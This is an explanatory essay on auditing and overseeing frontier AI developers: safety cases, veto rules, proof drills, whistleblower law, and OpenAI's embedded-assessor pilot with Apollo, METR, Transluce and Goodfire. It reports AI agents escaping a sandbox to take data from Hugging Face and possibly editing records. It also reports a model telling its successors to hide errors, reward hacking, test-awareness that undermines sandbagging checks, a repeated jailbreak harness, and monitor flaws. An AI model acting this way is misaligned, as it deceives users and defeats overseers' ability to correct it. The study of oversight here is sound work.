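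Suppose the dissenting engineer comes from the payments team. She has a week, no stake in the launch, and instructions to argue against it. She raises the problem of criminals with ten accounts. The head of the chat service can't ignore her, because the head of safety won't sign until he answers her. He limits each payment card to one account. The release memo to the chief executive must then include the fact that the company has no evidence about criminals with several cards.

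The auditor checks that the outsider received the plan's hash before the first run, that the engineer doesn't report to the head of the chat service, and that his answer came before the release. If testing began on 3 September and the hash arrived on 5 September, she reports the delay to the board, even if the model turns out to be safe. She doesn't decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

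### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that move this process earlier. They call for a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run begins, since a model can do damage during training, as OpenAI's agents did during tests in July.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, each with the power to veto the training run. The reviewers would include a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo the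 effects.

Letting any one reviewer veto a run can stop many more flawed runs than majority voting. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot a serious flaw half the time, independently of the others. The company stops about 88% of flawed runs if any one of them can veto, but only 50% if two have to agree. The drawback is that reviewers also object to sound runs. If each wrongly objects to 10% of them, individual vetoes stop 27% of sound runs, compared with about 3% under majority voting. In practice, three managers who read the same document and work for the same chief executive are not independent, so the gain in safety would be smaller.

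The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical side. Developers should store agent transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as write-once storage accounts. This would have helped METR, which couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop the run if that rate exceeds a set limit.

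An urgent alert should reach someone on call, and the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. This covers unanswered alerts, but it would probably not have changed what happened on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff responded to an alert and let the test continue. To cover that case, the run would need to stay paused until a second person agreed to restart it.

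OpenAI has put only some of this into force, as far as its public statements show:

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Staff pause activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes | In force since August for training runs and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safety cases, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release | In force by 18 November, by OpenAI's own account |
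| Individual vetoes, performance reviews and automatic pauses for unanswered alerts | Recommended in September, when OpenAI was starting to put its recommendations into practice |
| Write-once storage of transcripts | Recommended in September |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants | A long-term aim, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" |

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use by employees or customers. The safety reviews described in November do cover such use. But OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, so it's unclear when either body has to be involved.

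OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that the checks can stop a product. The company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi gives OpenAI credit for this and thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully implemented them. But Altman described the cancellation as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. The checks would face a harder test if the head of safety opposed releasing a model that customers badly wanted.

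### What developers' frameworks promise

Companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and manage severe risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all name people or bodies that approve important decisions, but they are less clear about who checks that staff followed the process.

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy lets the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each veto large advances in capability. The commentary warns that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and treats it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. The previous version promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the officer responsible for the policy, and a way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

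Under Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a response plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" once a model reaches an alert threshold. Three councils are listed as examples, joined by "and/or". An auditor would have trouble finding a breach, because approval by almost any senior committee would satisfy the rule.

In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). In it, the company promises a written justification for accepting a model's risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

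These promises are specific enough for an auditor to check. However, OpenAI assigns the checking to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and doesn't mention an internal audit team that reports to the board. Its legal department also oversees changes to the framework. In Schuett's terms, OpenAI has described a second line but no third. Lawyers are also likely to focus on whether the company meets its obligations, which is narrower than whether its safety claims are true.

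The most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It predates Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's second framework. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%.

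Assurance was the weakest part of the companies' plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%. Stelling and colleagues use the word more narrowly than usual, to mean affirmative evidence that a model is safe when security and misuse safeguards aren't enough, mainly for the risk of losing human control. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for describing what such evidence should establish. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. None committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

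Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Governance also had the widest gap between the median, 20%, and the best combination of existing answers, 75%. This is encouraging in one way, because a company can copy a competitor's reporting lines without a scientific breakthrough. Low scores on assurance are easier to excuse, because researchers still don't know how to prove that a capable model has no hidden goals.

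These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The study also takes its benchmark from an earlier proposal that some of its own authors helped write, so other risk specialists might weight the criteria differently. The zeros are more reliable than the rankings because seeing that a document never mentions internal audit takes less judgment than deciding whether a vague sentence deserves 25% or 50%.

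### Proof drills

A board can test with fairly little effort whether its company's records can explain a decision. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that staff regularly pick one recent decision influenced by AI and try to reconstruct it from the file. His proposal is for businesses that use AI for tasks such as sorting customer complaints. In his example, a firm is asked why it gave a safety complaint low priority. It can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record linking the complaint to the AI's output and the final decision.

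The same drill suits an AI developer's own decisions. Suppose that on 14 October, the ransomware company's monitor flagged an account that had made six suspicious requests, and an employee cleared the alert. In December an auditor picks this case at random and gives the monitoring team 72 hours, which Bouzoukas suggests as a starting point for some kinds of work. His four types of record supply the checklist:

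| Record | What the file must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The requests, the flag and the decision, each with a time | Complete |
| System in force | The snapshot's hash, and the monitor's version and alert threshold that day | Threshold missing |
| Basis for the decision | The transcript and anything else the employee looked at, with its source | Complete |
| Responsibility | Who cleared the alert and why, who could have overruled it, and what changed afterwards | No reason given |

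Under a strict rule, a company would pass only if someone from another team, using only the file, could fill in every row within the time limit from records made at the time of the events. Staff could explain what a record means but could not fill gaps from memory. Any missing item is a failure, so this company fails. A named person then has to fix the cause, for instance by making the monitor save its threshold with every flag and block staff from closing an alert without a written reason. The retest uses a case from after the fix, because a reason added to the October file in December would not be a record made at the time.

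Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a weak control, not as proof of wrongdoing. A single passed drill also proves little. If a fifth of the company's files are incomplete, it has an 80% chance of passing one random drill but only a 7% chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. The auditor also needs to choose from a complete list of alerts, since an unrecorded decision can't be selected.

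A company can keep complete records of a terrible decision. If OpenAI had kept the 27 June alert, the transcript, the names of the staff on call and their reasons for letting the test continue, it would have passed a drill on that case. The drill would at least have shown those reasons to someone from another team, who might have disagreed with them.

### Reporting channels and California's SB 53

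Employees often know about a problem before it appears in any audit. In September OpenAI introduced a process for any employee to flag suspected misaligned behaviour to the safety and alignment teams. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* states that the company will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer. OpenAI will publish reports before it has fully fixed the behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

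This should be much faster than before. OpenAI had discovered at least two of the six incidents in its first batch on 25 May, more than three months earlier. But the company picks the track for each case, and the most serious cases are likely to go on the one without a fixed deadline. An auditor could check how many cases went on that track and how long they stayed.

An employee whose complaint is about her managers needs more than a channel for reporting strange model behaviour. Schuett suggests internal audit as the contact point for whistleblowers, because it doesn't answer to the executives they may be complaining about. With such a contact point, the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives could have taken their warning to someone who could report directly to the board.

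California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected some of these employees since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

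Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The threshold for danger is also high, and someone who warns that a test has poor monitoring may not be able to connect it to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers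 their jobs* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after suspecting them of such a disclosure.

### Cost, delay and written dissent

OpenAI's stronger controls have required extensive engineering and caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that OpenAI also says its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI has a reason to emphasise these costs because it is campaigning for common standards, and neither site gives figures. The costs are still plausible, because a paused training run leaves expensive hardware idle or forces the company to find other work for it.

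Conventional audits are too slow for this industry. High-risk areas normally get one audit a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so three models might appear between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, the month after GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor who began a rapid review when the first model launched might still have been working on it when the second did.

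Auditors can avoid much of this delay by examining parts of the company that change slowly. Gomez and colleagues point out that findings about logging, access controls and the right to approve a release stay accurate longer than findings about a model's behaviour, which date quickly. Software can also do some of the checking. OpenAI's Control Room already requires an ID for every research job, and a company could set up such a system to withhold IDs from training runs that lack a signed safety case.

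Written dissent carries a legal risk. If the payments engineer writes that criminals will open ten accounts, and they do, a hospital's lawyers will want her report because it shows that the company knew. California already calls the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, and a memo predicting that attack would be powerful evidence. Copying in a lawyer doesn't make an ordinary safety report confidential, and US courts have recognised a privilege for candid self-criticism only inconsistently. Companies may respond by asking staff to raise objections in person, or by having lawyers soften them.

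That is probably a mistake even for the company. OpenAI's employees put their warning in emails, which reporters obtained even without a formal dissent process. A company with no dissenting report may still have to explain such emails, and it will have no dated record that it took the objection seriously. A written answer such as "we limited accounts per card and accepted the rest of the risk for these reasons" would help the company defend a reasonable decision. It would do little to defend an unreasonable one, which is part of the reason to require it.

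SB 53 sharpens this tension. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. An honest internal audit may produce the evidence for such a fine. Regulators could reduce the incentive to avoid looking for breaches by treating those a company finds, reports and repairs more leniently than those it leaves for others to discover.

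### When the paperwork becomes the goal

Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach. Investigators later found that attackers had exploited known vulnerabilities the company had left unpatched. Gomez and colleagues use the case to show that a company can pass an audit of its governance documents while the controls described in them are failing. An auditor of an AI company should therefore test some of the controls herself, for instance by submitting a training run without a safety case to see whether anything stops it.

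David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that the main problem is culture, and that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. His view is worth taking seriously because he produced the documents that outsiders read as evidence of care. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game a rule will find a way, but wants better rules and laws as well. Robinson's own examples to follow are nuclear plants and busy airports, which have many written procedures as well as strong safety cultures.

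Performance reviews could encourage staff either to report incidents or to hide them. If a manager loses a bonus whenever her team reports an incident, she will probably hear about fewer incidents. It would be safer to judge her on how quickly her team reported problems and whether the fixes worked, and to reserve penalties for concealment.

A board can also ask how many of the past year's dissenting reports changed a claim, a safeguard or a release date. If engineers wrote 30 reports and none changed anything, they are probably writing them because the checklist requires it.

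## Giving outside assessors access and independence

A company pays the internal auditors and dissenting engineers who check it, and most of what they find stays inside the company. Outside assessors are freer to publish, but they depend on the company for access. How useful their report is therefore depends on what they could see, who chose what they saw, and who could stop them from writing about it.

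### Testing a model, assessing a safeguard, auditing a company

Most outside work so far has tested models. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory experiments. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports, in a result dated 9 July 2026, that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models.

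Two days later, OpenAI's agents, a few of them running on Sol, were taking data from Hugging Face. Apollo's finding may still be right, because it compared the model with others that could also have been risky. The attack also needed a leaky sandbox, which a test of the model would not reveal.

Assessing a safeguard means attacking the filter, monitor or sandbox itself. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, and they found several new vulnerabilities (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

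A company audit is broader. The auditor checks whether the company as a whole does what it says, for example whether a manager in a hurry can start a training run without the required safety case. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Treating Apollo's July result as a verdict on OpenAI's safety would be what they call an "abstraction error", which means judging the whole by one part.

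### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains a scale for describing how much confidence an audit can support. Its four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
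| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A higher AAL means readers can have more confidence in an audit's result, whether the company passes or fails. For example, readers could have more confidence in one company's failure at AAL-2 than in another's pass at AAL-1.

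Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's monitors covered every training run in October. With the least access, she can only read the monitoring records the company gives her. With deeper access, she can compare them with the cluster's own list of jobs and interview the engineers who were on call. To rule out deception altogether, she would need to know that no second cluster exists and that nobody edited the list of jobs. That requires a trustworthy account of all the company's computing power, which is much harder to get. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to information about how computing power is allocated, as well as to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

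They would have auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between. For secrets that a company won't hand over, they suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. AI summaries need caution after METR's experience with AI analysts on the Hugging Face investigation. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)).

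The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably do some of the auditing. They know better than most what access an assessor needs, but they would also benefit if companies had to let in more assessors. The paper's scale is still useful, because an assessor who states a level discloses how much she took on trust.

### What OpenAI considers a valid evaluation

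In May 2026, six months before it announced its embedded assessors, OpenAI published a guide to outside testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Its main argument is that evaluators should first decide what kind of claim they are testing and then choose a harness to suit it.

Evaluators testing a claim about what a model can do should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build, because a poor setup can produce a low score even when the model is capable. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the token budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest budget, so the score was only a lower limit on the model's ability.

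Comparisons between models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. METR does this when it estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup.

To test a claim about safeguards, evaluators should use the strongest attack that the relevant attacker could carry out. The institute's testers found a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that kept reapplying the jailbreak, even after the safeguards blocked a request. Testers who typed each request by hand might have found the same weakness but underestimated what a patient criminal could do with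 it.

OpenAI also recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success. The ransomware company's failure rate of 0.4% means that about one attempt in 250 succeeds. If each attempt costs 20 cents, an attacker would spend about $50 on average to get working ransomware, which gives a different impression of the risk than "99.6% blocked".

Evaluators should read samples of the transcripts for signs that the score is misleading. The model may have refused tasks it could do, seen the answers before, or been given tasks that nobody could complete. It may also have found a shortcut that earns credit without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. When people checked the successes and excluded those that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

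Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored at least 99.6% on every set of questions, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the scores weaker evidence against sandbagging, because a model that performs honestly when it suspects a test might not do so otherwise. Apollo could detect this suspicion only because it had access to the model's reasoning, which it and METR have had in OpenAI's evaluations since GPT-5.

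This is good advice, and much of it would make OpenAI's own models look more dangerous. However, a developer could abuse OpenAI's warning that testers with too large a budget may overstate a problem. The warning is correct, but a company that dislikes a result can nearly always call the budget unrealistic. Both sides should therefore agree on the budget before the test.

The playbook also leaves out the hardest subject, which is how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, or a model's propensity to misbehave. OpenAI says in a footnote that it doesn't try to settle this question, but most of its embedded assessors now have to evaluate misalignment.

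### From the September pledges to the November pilot

An embedded assessor works inside the company with access to non-public material. In September, Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on the 12th Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Within ten days, OpenAI had published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers normally allow such a delay because publishing an unpatched weakness helps attackers. But the delay needs a deadline, or the company can postpone an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

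The agreements came on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, rewards, monitoring records, approved staff | The public, in two reports, after redaction |
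| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | The public, for released models only; a board committee gets everything |
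| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and Mother Jones quotes its view that assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled what it will cover.

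Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Unlike the others, it will help OpenAI debug and align its models. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but people who help build a model are poorly placed to assess it independently.

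### Transluce's terms

The assessors have published some of their terms, and those from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, are especially clear. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce's staff will be able to read the models' raw chains of thought and run some of their own tests, and they will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse.

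Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks. Each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so the directors responsible for safety won't have to rely only on what the executives choose to tell them.

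Transluce controls the content of its public report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious. By METR's count, an unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents on the message board behind the July attack. If Transluce had examined that model in June and found the problem, these terms would have kept the results out of its public report.

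Other assessors should copy Transluce's promise to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Refusing access then has a downside for the company, and readers can judge whether the missing material mattered.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions.
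2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

One report covers the first claim, and a second covers the others. To test the first, Apollo can search training transcripts for cases where the model was highly rewarded for deceiving someone. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, share the results of reinforcement learning runs with rewards and available reasoning, and let Apollo question intermediate checkpoints. The claim is already in some doubt for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has disclosed that, during training, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo would have to decide whether this counts as subversion and whether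 training rewarded it.

A single genuine attempt would refute the third claim, but finding none supports it only if the fourth claim is true. Suppose models made four attempts last year. If OpenAI's monitors detect each attempt half the time, there is about a 6% chance that they missed all four. If they detect one in ten, the chance is 66%, and a clean record is almost worthless as evidence. Apollo should therefore measure how well the monitors work before relying on a clean record, and the natural way to do so would be to plant violations and see how many the monitors detect.

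OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask for confidential information to be redacted from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

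This arrangement is better than the terms of the summer's monitoring exercise, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. But Apollo's reports may still include a conclusion without its evidence. Apollo can say the evidence existed, but readers have to decide whether to believe Apollo.

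The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it (in a company statement, not a hardware attestation). Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend in October. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it can't see those records, it can ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

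A reasonable argument for this rule is that engineers can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct them. But Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it heard before publishing, and with a short list of approved interviewees, managers could often guess who said it.

### What critics say is missing

The most common criticism is that assessors' access doesn't resemble an employee's, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation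 becomes substantive.

Interviews matter because an assessor often doesn't know which records to request until someone mentions them. Internal messages matter for a similar reason. In May, weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. An assessor who could read the team's discussions might have learned of it then, without having to know whom to ask or what to ask about.

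OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

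Some limits on assessors' access are easy to defend. According to CNA, AI companies worry that assessors could take proprietary information to rivals, and some assessors also work with other developers. Slack messages may include medical matters and legal advice as well as safety discussions, but a company could open its safety, security and research channels and keep a list of what it excluded. It is harder to justify requiring employees to go through the company before raising a safety concern with an assessor.

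The most important gap may be that, as thezvi notes, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For instance, OpenAI says that staff pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. An auditor with the alert log could check a sample of cases in a few days. METR's second assessment might cover this, if METR and OpenAI agree on it. The pilot gives assessors unusually deep access on a few narrow questions, but not the view of the whole company that assurance level AAL-2 requires.

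Mother Jones goes further and argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of it and can set different terms for each assessor. Different terms make sense when the assessors are studying different things. But OpenAI's final say over access is a weakness. Allowing appeals to a board committee, as the pilot does, only partly corrects it, because that committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

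Anthropic's pledge needs the same scrutiny. Outside evaluators have continued to publish work on the company, and Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much AI has sped up the company's development of new models. Such reports are valuable, but a report on one subject doesn't fulfill Anthropic's promise of employee-level access.

### The three dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the attack.

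The three see the November terms as a retreat. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, and he accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. All three argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

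The three former employees' main factual claim is that the access falls short of the promise. Transluce has confirmed this for its own pilot, so the claim doesn't depend on the word of people who may judge OpenAI harshly because they have just lost their jobs. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss the three without knowing what they shared and what the rules allowed.

Future assessments could suffer even if OpenAI was right. An employee who meets with an Apollo researcher now has a strong reason to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits or makes an honest mistake about them.

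### What the rules demand

The November terms are the result of negotiation because the law gives assessors few rights of their own. The main rules and proposals differ widely:

| Rule | What it provides for outside assessment | Force |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Independent assessments of safety controls | Voluntary; six companies signed in September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose how they use outside assessors | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
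| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosures by large developers | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the state certify developers that apply | A proposal, with optional certification |
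| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | AI auditors enrol with the state, and the public can report their misconduct | A proposal, with enrolment from 2027 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are binding but mainly require disclosure. A developer could probably comply by admitting that it used no outside assessors for a model. The EU code is stronger as written, since developers that sign it promise to use qualified independent evaluators. But they can skip this if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception addresses a real shortage of evaluators, but a company that starts looking late is more likely to qualify for it.

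### Licensed auditors and lenient ones

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed to do the audits. A public body would still supervise the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised US financial auditors since the scandals that brought down Arthur Andersen. The new body would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

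One objection to relying on licensed auditors is that companies will shop for lenient ones. Suppose a company has a weak system and each of five licensed auditors independently has a 20% chance of passing it. If the company can try them one after another and publish only the first pass, it has about a 67% chance of getting one. Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but competent ones can still learn that they lose customers by being strict.

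A valuable certificate makes the temptation stronger. As introduced, SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. The scheme's appeal is that this defence would encourage developers to get certified, but it would also make a lenient certifier worth a lot of money to them.

Standard terms of engagement would help, as would requiring companies to disclose every auditor they approached or dismissed. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period before moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. They regard new ways of paying auditors as urgent.

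Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, removes the most direct pressure, but the assessor still needs the company's goodwill. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore be writing up the first assessment, and negotiating redactions, at about the time it needs OpenAI to agree to the second. An unpaid assessor also has to find donors, who may have their own views on AI.

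Insurers could pay instead. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has the right incentive, because it loses money if its auditor is too lenient. This works only for losses that insurers are willing to cover, and they have been asking regulators for permission to exclude some AI risks. Governments could also pay for assessments out of taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. But politicians who want a national AI industry to succeed may not welcome bad news about it.

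The best evidence is for a fourth arrangement, paying assessors from a central fund. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the economists made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

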